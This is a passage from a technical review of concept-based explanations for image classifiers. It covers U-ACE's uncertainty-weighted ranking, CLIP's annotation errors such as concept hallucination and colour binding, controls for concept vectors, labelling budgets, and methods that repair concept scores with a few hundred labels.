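The angle θ is measured in CLIP's space, while α compares two lists of numbers over the probe images. Treating them as angles between vectors in the same space is safe if the embeddings vary about equally in every direction, but CLIP's embeddings occupy a narrow cone. The fit can also be misleadingly high when the scores have a large mean relative to their spread. If the scores for "striped" have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.02, a vector with the same activation for every image would have a cosine of 0.995 with them, although it doesn't distinguish striped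 images from others. The fit is informative only after each list's mean is subtracted from it.

### From errors to a ranking

U-ACE then predicts the target model's logit for a class as a weighted sum of the concept activations. If activation k is off by εₖ, the predicted logit is off by wₖεₖ, where wₖ is the concept's weight. Such errors should not change a good explanation much, so concepts with large errors should have small weights.

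Piratla and colleagues build this in through a prior, a probability distribution for each weight before any logits are taken into account:

wₖ ~ N(0, λ/εₖ²)

Here εₖ is the average of the error sₖ(x) over the probe images, and λ is a constant. Under this prior, wₖεₖ has variance λ for every concept. The prior variance for the concept with a fit of 0.3 is (0.92/0.42)², or almost five, times smaller than for the one with a fit of 0.9.

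The difference is even larger because the poorly fitted concept's activations are also three times smaller, so it would need three times the weight to have the same effect on the logit. For equal changes in CLIP's score, the prior variance of a concept's effect is about 43 times (9 × 4.8) smaller at a fit of 0.3.

Because the prior is Gaussian, the distribution of the weights given the logits has a closed form. Let M be the matrix of mean activations, with a row for each concept and a column for each image. Let y be the list of the class's logits, β the inverse of the variance of the noise in them, and E the diagonal matrix of the errors εₖ. The weights then have a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ and mean μ:

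Σ = (β M Mᵀ + E²/λ)⁻¹

μ = β Σ M y

The mean μ is also the solution of a ridge regression in which each concept has its own penalty:

minimise β‖y − Mᵀw‖² + (1/λ) Σₖ εₖ²wₖ² over w

The table shows the result of applying this to each of the two concepts above separately, assuming that CLIP's score is 0.25 on every image and that β × λ × the number of images is 100.

| | Fit 0.9 | Fit 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
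| Mean activation | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| Error | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Prior variance, for λ = 1 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Share of the least-squares weight that remains | 97% | 40% |

With ten times as many images and the same β and λ, the second concept would keep 87 per cent of its least-squares weight, even though its vector would be no better than before. A large set of probe images can therefore override the prior without reducing the error that the prior is meant to limit.

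U-ACE ranks concepts by a score, which is a concept's mean weight divided by its standard deviation, μₖ/√Σₖₖ. The score measures how sure one can be that the weight differs from zero, rather than how large it is. A concept with a weight of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 2, while one with a weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 5 and ranks higher. A hospital that wants to know which feature changes a diagnosis most should look at the weights as well as the ranks.

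### Too many concepts, or too few

A vocabulary is over-complete if it contains many concepts irrelevant to the prediction. Piratla and colleagues analyse a case in which one concept determines the logit and the rest are irrelevant but noisy. An ordinary linear fit gives each irrelevant concept a random weight, and the probability that the relevant concept ranks first falls exponentially with the number of concepts.

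Suppose each irrelevant concept independently has one chance in a thousand of getting a larger weight than the right one. With 100 concepts in total, the right one comes first with a probability of 0.999⁹⁹, or 91 per cent. With 1,000 concepts it's 37 per cent, and with 5,000 it's less than 1 per cent. U-ACE avoids this by including the noise in the penalty, which brings the weights of the noisy concepts close to zero.

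The protection covers only concepts with a poor fit. If the target model represents grass well, "grass" has a small error, and U-ACE won't shrink its weight much even if the zebra logit is associated with grass only because zebras stand on it.

Near-synonyms are another problem, and the formula for the score makes it worse. Suppose the images provide 99 times as much information about a concept as the prior, and its least-squares weight is 1 in units where the prior variance is 1. On its own, the concept has a mean weight of 0.99, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a score of 9.9. If the vocabulary also contains an exact copy under another name, the images don't determine how the weight divides between the two, so each gets a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.71 and a score of 0.7. An important concept can therefore drop far down the ranking because the vocabulary contains both "sea" and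 "ocean". Removing near-duplicates beforehand helps prevent this, as well as shortening the list.

An under-complete vocabulary has the opposite fault, since it lacks the concepts that matter. One might expect every weight to be near zero then, but an ordinary fit can return enormous ones. Piratla and colleagues show this with two irrelevant concepts that are almost identical. Let the logit equal s, the amount of stripes, and let the vocabulary contain only "sky" and "cloud", with activations

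sky = 0.02s + g

cloud = 0.01s + g

where g has nothing to do with stripes. Subtracting one from the other cancels g and leaves 0.01s, so the logit is exactly 100 × sky − 100 × cloud. The fit is perfect, and the explanation is that the model strongly favours sky and strongly dislikes clouds.

A penalty on the size of the weights prevents such large values. If s and g are independent with variance 1, adding 0.01 times each squared weight to the average squared error reduces the weights from 100 and −100 to about 0.5 and −0.5. The two concepts then account for about 1 per cent of the variance in the logit, which correctly reflects their weak relationship to it. Reporting this percentage next to a ranking would help readers notice when a vocabulary is missing something important, because some concept always ranks first, even if none of the listed concepts matters.

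An ordinary ridge penalty would also prevent the weights of 100, but U-ACE sets the penalty separately for each concept, based on how well the target model represents it.

### How well the rankings hold up

Piratla and colleagues first tested U-ACE on models where they could control how much the model relied on a feature. They added a tag to photographs and varied how strongly it correlated with the class during training. U-ACE gave the tag more importance the more a model depended on it, as a good estimator should. Like the support devices on Nicolson's x-rays, a visible tag is an easy case because both CLIP and the target model can detect it.

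For a harder test, they returned to the scene classifier and the two datasets that Ramaswamy and colleagues had used. No one has a list of what the classifier relies on, so they used a ranking computed from the human concept labels as the reference and measured how far each method deviated from it. On ADE20K, the deviation was 0.09 for U-ACE, 0.13 for TCAV, 0.16 for a baseline adapted from Label-free CBM, and 0.19 for one adapted from Post-hoc CBM.

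They also measured how much each method's explanations changed between ADE20K and Pascal. The shift was 0.19 for U-ACE and between 0.32 and 0.41 for the others. The ranking from human labels also shifted by 0.41, so the reference for the first test is unstable. U-ACE's deviation of 0.09 from that reference means that it comes close to what someone with the labels would have found on ADE20K, but the classifier may use different concepts.

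A useful estimator must be close to the reference as well as stable, because one that set every weight to zero would have a shift of zero. Piratla and colleagues tuned the baselines to test whether they could achieve both, and found that they could match U-ACE on quality or on shift, but not on both. This is the best evidence that the concept-specific prior has a benefit that stronger regularisation doesn't provide.

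The most practical test used ready-made models and a vocabulary of thousands of concepts. It covered 40 classes, each with a known spurious feature, which is something that tends to accompany the class but isn't part of it. U-ACE ranked that feature among its top 50 concepts for 36 of the classes and among its top 10 for 25. A random ranking would place very few of these features that high.

Someone who reads ten concepts per class would find the known fault in 25 of the 40 classes. Finding it in 11 more classes would take a list of 50 concepts, which is longer than almost anyone in Ramaswamy's study wanted. The test measures only whether the known feature is on the list. Piratla and colleagues give examples of the other concepts but don't measure how many are relevant, so we can't tell how many false leads a user would follow for each real one. They also did not run a user study.

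### CLIP's mistakes have no error bar

The larger limitation is that U-ACE treats CLIP's scores as correct. Its error measures how well the target model can reproduce those scores. If CLIP can't match a description to images and its scores are close to random, the fit will be poor and the concept will get a small weight, so U-ACE partly accounts for this case.

A consistent mistake is more dangerous. In Janizek's experiments, CLIP confused dermatologists' purple ink with "purpura/petechiae". A skin classifier that represents the ink well could closely reproduce CLIP's scores for that concept, so the fit would be near 1 and the error small. U-ACE would then report with high confidence that the classifier relies on bleeding under the skin.

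*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) is a later attempt to measure this kind of error at its source, though for bottlenecks whose concept labels come from a language model. It quantifies the uncertainty of each label, with guarantees that don't depend on assuming a particular probability distribution, and uses the result in training. It also notes that sorting labels by reliability may leave some concepts with few examples, and that a bottleneck trained in the ordinary way tends to ignore those concepts.

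Something similar should be possible for CLIP's scores, but guarantees of this kind usually require some cases where the right answer is known, so a user would have to label a sample of images for at least some concepts. This would take far less work than labelling a training set, and the sample could show which of CLIP's scores need a wider margin of error.

### One large estimate or many small ones

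Researchers who study uncertainty in sensitivity tests disagree about how to get a reliable ranking from a fixed number of labelled and random images. Wenkmann and Garreau would divide the random images among several runs and average the TCAV scores, while Schnoor and colleagues would use every image for a single vector and a smoothed score.

Suppose a photograph's true sensitivity is positive and twice the standard error of the estimate from a vector fitted to all the images. That vector then gives the correct sign 98 per cent of the time. Dividing the images into four batches doubles the standard error for each batch, so each gives the correct sign only 84 per cent of the time. The expected average of the four votes is therefore 0.84, which is closer to the neutral 0.5. The variance of that average is also higher, at 0.033 compared with 0.022 for the single vote.

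If the true sensitivity is zero, a single vote is a coin toss with a variance of 0.25. Splitting then helps a great deal, because averaging four votes reduces the variance to 0.06. Wenkmann and Garreau had this borderline case in mind, which explains how both sides can be partly right.

In Schnoor's Gaussian model, the smoothed score can match the average of the split runs with roughly a third less variance. The single vector is therefore the better choice for ranking concepts if the estimate of its covariance is sound.

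Text-based methods don't sample concept images, but their probe images are still a sample. One could refit each vector on many random resamples of the probe images and use the covariance of the results in the smoothed score. This would give an error for the vector's direction, which a sensitivity test needs but U-ACE's regression doesn't. The error would cover only the variation from sampling within one collection. Resampling ADE20K, for example, can't add the dog images in Pascal, so a user who can obtain a second collection should compute the ranking on both.

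## Checking the scores and the vector

Computing a ranking on two image collections shows how much the ranking depends on the images, but both versions still use CLIP's scores. People have to label some of the images with high scores for "striped" to check whether they have stripes. The vector then needs separate tests, since it can reproduce accurate scores without corresponding to anything the target model learned.

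### Comparing annotations with human labels

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on three datasets with human concept labels. One was the bird photographs, with 112 attributes. The others were CelebA, which contains celebrities' faces labelled with attributes such as eyeglasses and hair colour, and Shapes3D, which contains computer-generated scenes labelled with descriptions such as "red wall" and "cube shaped object".

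They tested CLIP, Grounding DINO (the detector behind VLG-CBM) and LLaVA-Phi3, a small multimodal language model that answered yes or no for each concept. Precision is the share of an annotator's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true positives that it finds. The table gives average precision, then average recall, in per cent:

| Annotator | Birds | Faces | Shapes3D |
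|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53, 58 | 58, 65 | 32, 30 |
| Grounding DINO | 97, 90 | 56, 54 | 18, 64 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 92, 66 | 69, 67 | 13, 13 |

CLIP had the best precision on Shapes3D, at just over 30 per cent. About one label in seven is positive, so LLaVA's precision of 13 per cent is no better than guessing. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes differ too much from the models' training images, since the models have surely learned what red and a cube are. The descriptions may also cause errors, because "red floor", "red wall" and "red object" are separate concepts, and an annotator that detects red but not where it is will confuse them.

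The high figures for birds may overstate how well the models detect concepts in the images. The question to LLaVA began by naming the species. If the labels are the usual majority votes, which are the same for every bird of a species, LLaVA could answer from the name without using the picture. VLG-CBM normally runs Grounding DINO only on the concepts listed for the image's own class, and if Debole and colleagues did the same, the lists alone could account for much of the 97 per cent. For CLIP, Debole and colleagues trained a logistic regression for each concept to turn its output into yes-or-no answers, so the figures don't show how well the raw scores would do with a simple threshold.

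Grounding DINO's precision was 97 per cent on one dataset and 18 per cent on another. Users therefore can't rely on someone else's audit and have to label a sample of their own images.

### Accurate classes from inaccurate concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained bottleneck models on the same human-chosen vocabularies and measured the concepts in several ways. One measure was leakage, which occurs when concept values carry information about the class that the named concepts don't contain.

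They sort the concepts by how strongly the human labels correlate with the class, weakest first. For each number ℓ, they train a linear classifier to predict the class from the human labels of the first ℓ concepts, and another from the bottleneck's values for those concepts. Let F_ℓ be the first classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and let gap_ℓ be the second classifier's score minus F_ℓ. Then

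leakage = Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0) / Σ (1 − F_ℓ)

Suppose three concepts have scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 from the human labels and 0.8, 0.8 and 0.85 from the bottleneck's values. The positive gaps add up to 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 and the largest possible total is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1, so the leakage is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5.

The other measure, disentanglement, is 1 if each of the bottleneck's values helps predict only one human-labelled concept, and 0 if each helps predict all of them equally. With four concepts, a value that is equally useful for predicting two of them and useless for the rest scores 0.5.

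The 2025 paper gives concept AUROCs below 0.5 for most of the text-based bottlenecks, which would be worse than guessing. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher values for what appear to be the same models, such as 0.72 instead of 0.31 for Label-free CBM on Shapes3D. The table uses the later values for AUROC and the 2025 results for everything else. Depending on the dataset, the class to predict is whether the scene contains a red pill-shaped object, the celebrity's recorded gender, or the bird's species.

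| Dataset | Source of concepts | Class F1 | Concept AUROC | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Faces | Human labels | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
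| Birds | Human labels | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

On the birds, Label-free CBM predicted the species better than VLG-CBM, although its concepts were slightly less accurate than guesses and VLG-CBM's were good. On the faces, both text-based models predicted the class better than the human-labelled one, although their concepts were far less accurate. Class accuracy is therefore a very poor guide to whether the concepts match their names, as the results from bottlenecks with random concepts already suggested.

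The leakage figures can mislead. Even the bottleneck trained on human labels had a leakage of 0.41 on faces. Its values are graded while the human labels are yes or no, so part of that leakage may be legitimate detail, such as how grey someone's hair is. The near-zero figures for birds may also be uninformative. If every bird of a species has the same human labels, a classifier trained on enough of those labels is nearly perfect, so the bottleneck can hardly do better.

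### Parts that aren't in the picture

An average AUROC of 0.7 can hide cases where the annotator infers a feature from the type of object instead of seeing it. Most images of foxes show a tail, so an annotator that answers "tail" whenever it recognises a fox will usually be right. Testing it on pictures of foxes whose tails are hidden would show whether it is detecting the tail or just the fox.

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, collected such pictures from ImageNet, the bird photographs and a set of historic buildings labelled with parts such as arches and domes. For each concept, they compared images of a class that normally has it, with the concept visible or not, and images of a class that never has it. These are CLIP's average scores, multiplied by 100:

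| Images | Usual class, concept visible | Usual class, concept absent | Other class, concept absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

On ImageNet, removing the part from view lowered the score by 0.17, and changing the class lowered it by another 4.36. Kazmierczak and colleagues report the spread of the scores. If those spreads are for single images and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, an image that shows the part outscores one of the same class that doesn't only 53 per cent of the time, and outscores one of the other class about 96 per cent of the time.

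They call this concept hallucination. Over repeated random samples, the group without the concept had the higher average score 40 per cent of the time for buildings and ImageNet, and 50 per cent of the time for birds. Guessing would also give 50 per cent, so the bird scores contained no usable information about whether the part was visible.

Subtracting a description's average score can't correct this error, because it doesn't change how the images rank. Kazmierczak and colleagues instead split the score into contributions from each image patch and each of the encoder's attention heads, and try to keep only those that come from the object. They report that bottlenecks built this way lose little classification accuracy.

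How much hallucination matters depends on the purpose. It is a serious fault in a bottleneck meant to show a doctor which signs appear in an x-ray, because the model would list the typical signs of a disease whether or not the patient has them. It matters less when ranking concepts for a whole class, but there it makes the class and its typical parts hard to tell apart.

### Yellow birds and yellow throats

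CLIP also tends to assign a bird's main colour to all its parts. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows the eight attributes with the highest CLIP scores for each of several birds. For one orange and black bird, most of the eight described parts as orange, including the wing, which is black. The list contained both "orange coloured throat" and "black coloured throat". These are a few chosen pictures, so they don't show how common the error is.

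The usual explanation is that CLIP treats a description as a bag of words, an unordered collection in which it doesn't matter which adjective belongs to which noun. If the embedding of "yellow throat" is roughly the sum of one vector for "yellow" and another for "throat", then

e · t ≈ e · (yellow) + e · (throat)

and a yellow bird with a black throat gets a high score, because the image contains both yellow and a throat. CLIP's training gives it little reason to do better, because the other captions in a batch rarely contain the same words with the adjectives swapped.

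The bag-of-words account doesn't explain where the information is lost. The image encoder might not record which part is yellow, or the text encoder might not record which noun "yellow" describes. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested both possibilities in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* and found that neither was the main problem.

In three datasets of synthetic scenes with two objects, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, such as "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere". It was right 50 to 56 per cent of the time. Linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings alone to name the attribute of a given object were right 95 to 99 per cent of the time on combinations that were not in the training data. Classifiers trained on text embeddings were right 99 or 100 per cent of the time.

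A linear classifier might pick up some of this from any large embedding. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders only to list the attributes present, without connecting them to objects. Classifiers trained on these encoders' embeddings reached 66 per cent on images and 85 per cent on text, well above chance but clearly below the results with CLIP's embeddings. A harder test used scenes of green spheres and red cubes that might also contain one red sphere. A classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings detected it more than 80 per cent of the time in scenes of up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own image-text scores did no better than chance.

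The problem is therefore mostly in how the two sets of embeddings are aligned. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a single matrix A, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers, so that the score becomes e · (At). This raised accuracy on one dataset from 58 to 95 per cent without changing either encoder. On a benchmark of real photographs, accuracy in matching attributes to objects rose only from 63 to 69 per cent, and recognition of single objects became slightly worse.

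The experiments concern separate objects, so applying their results to the parts of one bird is an inference. Accuracy on images also fell gradually, from about 90 to 60 per cent, as scenes became more crowded, which is a reason for some caution. Still, if the image embedding records the colour of the throat, CLIP's space contains a vector that can be used to detect it, and the text "yellow throat" doesn't point to that vector. A few labelled images of birds might be enough to find it.

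### Controls for the vector

Suppose the scores for "striped" agree well with human labels, and a vector fitted in the target model reproduces those scores. The vector's match to the scores could still have several uninteresting explanations, and each needs a different control.

The vector may overfit the probe images. If 1,000 images were given random scores, a vector with 512 entries fitted by least squares would explain about 51 per cent of the variance on those images, a correlation of 0.71. On new images, the correlation would be around zero. LG-CAV's experiments with ResNet-18 used about this many images and entries, although its loss isn't ordinary least squares. Fit should therefore be measured on held-out images, as it is in Label-free CBM.

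A good held-out fit is weak evidence that the target model represents this concept in particular. CLIP's scores for most descriptions depend on the same broad features of an image, and any capable image model represents many of those. If an alignment map explains 60 per cent of the variance in CLIP's embeddings, it also explains about 60 per cent of the variance along a typical random direction, so even a meaningless description can reach a correlation of 0.77. The relevant comparison is with the fit for descriptions of similar length and frequency that are unrelated to the images.

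The same descriptions can be used to test whether a sensitivity is statistically significant, much as Kim's random image sets are for labelled vectors. If four of 99 irrelevant descriptions produce a sensitivity at least as large as that of "striped", the p-value is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. Huang's comparison of LG-CAV with random vectors is easier to pass, because a random vector reflects none of the structure in CLIP's scores.

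To test the vector for hallucination, one can shuffle the scores within each class, so that each zebra image gets another zebra image's score. This preserves each class's average score but breaks the link between individual images and their scores. If a vector fitted to the shuffled scores detects stripes as well as the original vector did, the original was only detecting classes that tend to be striped. The test requires class labels but no concept labels.

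Fitting the vector on an untrained copy of the target model, with the same layers but random weights, tests whether the result depends on anything the model learned. Random layers still preserve a lot of pixel information, and a linear function may be able to recover an image's main colour from their outputs. If "red" fits the untrained copy as well as the trained model, the vector reflects information already present in the input. The representations have to be standardised first, because a network with random weights gives nearly the same output for every image, and the fit could fail for numerical reasons alone.

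Koishigarina and colleagues ran this control on CLIP. The classifier trained to detect the red sphere stayed at chance with a randomly initialised CLIP, so the trained model's success came from training. They tested only labelled classifiers in CLIP, so their result doesn't show how text-based vectors would behave in an untrained target model.

Nicolson's test with a planted fault is a stricter version of the same idea. It used the same vision-language model and sentences for two x-ray models that differed only in their training data, so the target model must have caused the extra sentences about devices. Few users can retrain their model with a known fault, but many have an earlier version or a second model trained on different data to compare it with.

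Repeating the scoring with a second vision-language model shows whether a result depends on the first. Debole and colleagues found that bottlenecks built with different annotators confused different concepts. On the face images, the most entangled concepts were "goatee" and "wearing lipstick" with LLaVA's labels, "goatee", "no beard" and "smiling" with CLIP's scores, and "gray hair" and "pale skin" with Grounding DINO's boxes. The bottlenecks also differed in their networks and training, so the annotators may not explain all of these differences.

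Huang and colleagues replaced the CLIP model behind LG-CAV and got similar concept accuracies, but two equally accurate vectors can point in different directions. Comparing the two vectors' sensitivities for the same class would be more informative. Agreement would be only moderate evidence that the vectors are correct, because models trained on similar captions are likely to share mistakes. Disagreement is more useful because it shows which concepts most need human labels.

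None of these controls removes a correlation that holds across all the probe images, such as the one between skis and snow. Testing for such a correlation requires some pictures of skis without snow and of snow without skis, to see which the "skis" vector ranks higher. Moayeri's search with separate thresholds for each concept can find candidates, but a person has to confirm them because the search depends on the same scores.

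### How many images to label

A check needs enough labels to distinguish a good vector from a mediocre one. Suppose a vector has an AUROC of A on n₁ images with the concept and n₂ without it. A standard approximation for the variance of that estimate is

[ A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n₁n₂)

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For an AUROC of 0.80 on 50 images of each kind, Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and the variance is 4.95/2,500. The standard error is therefore about 0.045, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.89.

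With ten images of each kind, the standard error is 0.10, so the true score could be anything from 0.6 to almost 1. With 200 of each, the standard error is 0.022. Fifty of each is enough to reject a vector that hardly works, but not to choose between two that score 0.80 and 0.84, unless both are tested on the same images and their errors largely cancel.

Collecting a hundred labels for every concept in a vocabulary of 5,000 would take half a million judgements, and text was meant to avoid that much labelling. It is usually better to label only the ten top-ranked concepts, which takes 1,000 judgements, because those are the concepts someone will act on.

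Finding 50 positive images is harder than labelling them. If one image in a hundred shows stripes, a random sample would need about 5,000 images to include 50 striped ones. Labelling only the images with the highest CLIP scores takes less work, but the user can't tell from those labels how many striped images CLIP missed. Suppose a user has 10,000 images and labels 50 of the 500 with the highest scores and 50 of the rest. If 30 of the first 50 are striped, about 300 of the top 500 probably are. If one of the other 50 is striped, there may be about 190 more among the remaining 9,500, so the top 500 would contain only 61 per cent of all the striped images. Because the second estimate is based on a single striped image, the true share could be anywhere between about 23 and 98 per cent. Most of the additional labels should therefore go to the images with lower scores.

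The sample should also cover several classes, because otherwise a zebra detector could be mistaken for a stripe detector. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a method that labels only a subset of images for each concept. It samples across classes both for images where the concept seems active and for images where it doesn't.

### Newer models as judges

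Multimodal language models have improved a great deal since LLaVA-Phi3, and letting them do the labelling would be convenient. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan et al., 2026) tested newer ones on a related task. People saw an image, its true class, and the predictions and top five concepts of two bottleneck models, and chose the more useful explanation. Five open multimodal models, none larger than about nine billion parameters, then rated each explanation from 1 to 9, and *CBX-Bench* summed their ratings.

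Leaving out ties, the combined ratings agreed with 70.7 per cent of the human preferences, where chance would give 50 per cent. The best single model reached 63.3 per cent and the worst 45.5. All three human raters agreed on only 31 per cent of the comparisons, and on those the combined ratings matched them 83 per cent of the time. Karadag and colleagues chose the rating scale and the way of combining the models based on how well the results agreed with these same human answers, so 70.7 per cent is probably slightly too high.

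This makes the models useful for comparing many explanations cheaply, but it doesn't show that they can detect whether a throat is yellow. An explanation can seem useful because its concepts are typical of the class, and concept hallucination produces just such concepts. Larger models may well label concepts more accurately than any in these studies. A user can test this by giving them the same hundred images that people labelled, without naming the class in the question.

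### Repairing concepts with a few hundred labels

If the check fails, the labels can also help to correct the scores, provided that some of them remain reserved for testing. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues keep the image encoder and replace the text. For each concept, they fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an image's value from labelled images with similar embeddings. The similarity of two embeddings z and z′ is

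α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²)

The covariance between two images' values falls to 61 per cent of its maximum at a distance of ρ, and to 1 per cent at 3ρ. An image far from all the labelled ones therefore gets a value close to the overall average and a large uncertainty.

The experiment started with 40 labelled images and added 60 in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. In each round, the method selected the concepts with the least certain predictions for labelling. The table compares the method's concept AUROCs with those of the best of three bottlenecks that use no concept labels (LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM) and those of an ordinary bottleneck trained on all the labels. DINO is an image model trained without any text.

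| Dataset | Share of images labelled | Best without labels | 340 images, CLIP | 340 images, DINO | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.71% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Faces | 1.4% | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Birds | 7.0% | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The largest gains were on skin lesions and Shapes3D. The skin "concepts" are seven diagnoses, which the text-based methods could hardly distinguish. On Shapes3D, CLIP's annotations had been poor, but its image embeddings contained nearly all the information needed. This fits Koishigarina's finding that the fault lies in the alignment between image and text embeddings.

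DINO was trained without captions, yet its embeddings worked slightly better than CLIP's on all four datasets. Once 340 images have labels, the written description no longer contributes to the concept's values, so the method is in effect an efficient way to use labels. The Gaussian process did best in six of the eight combinations of dataset and embedding, but for faces and skin lesions with DINO, a linear classifier trained on the same number of labelled images did at least as well.

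The Gaussian process did have a clear advantage in calibration. When a model is well calibrated, concepts given a probability of 80 per cent are present about 80 per cent of the time, so someone can rely on the probabilities to decide which images to check by hand. The Gaussian process had a calibration error between 0.02 and 0.04 on every dataset, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the bottlenecks without labels.

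Selvaraj and colleagues add a correction to CLIP's text scores. A new linear layer takes the average of CLIP's image patches and predicts the correction for each concept. They train the layer with three losses: one for the class, one for the few available concept labels, and one that makes the concept values of two images similar if the images share a class and different otherwise.

| Dataset | Labelled images per class | Concept accuracy before and after (%) | Class accuracy before and after (%) |
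|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 9 | 24.4, 63.5 | 75.8, 81.5 |
| RIVAL10 | 8 | 58.9, 77.5 | 95.6, 98.5 |
| Animals | 10 | 49.0, 81.1 | 90.1, 93.2 |

Nine images for each of 200 species makes 1,800 images, or 30 per cent of the training set, and labelling them for 312 attributes takes more than 560,000 judgements. The starting level of 24.4 per cent also depends on how one turns scores into yes-or-no answers. Yamaguchi and colleagues reached 60.5 per cent on the same attributes with CLIP and no labels.

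The loss that pulls images of a class together is a more serious concern. It rewards the model for giving a fox with a hidden tail the same value for "tail" as any other fox, which is the error Kazmierczak and colleagues measured. Concept accuracy won't reveal this if the labels describe the class rather than the picture. Some of the animal attributes, such as "smelly" and "hunter", aren't visible in a photograph, so a model can only get them right by recognising the animal. The method's result on white blood cells is more convincing in this respect, because there was no class to predict. Accuracy on 31 cell attributes rose from 42.6 to 64.2 per cent, close to the 66.1 per cent of an unrestricted classifier, but the method needed half the labels to do this.

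Both methods improve concepts inside CLIP or DINO. To explain a different target model, a user can estimate corrected values for all the probe images with the Gaussian process and fit the vector to those instead of CLIP's scores. A user can also fit an ordinary concept vector to most of the labelled images and compare it with the text-based vector on the rest. If a fifth of 340 labelled images show the concept, there are 68 positive examples, more than twice the 30 that Kim and colleagues used.
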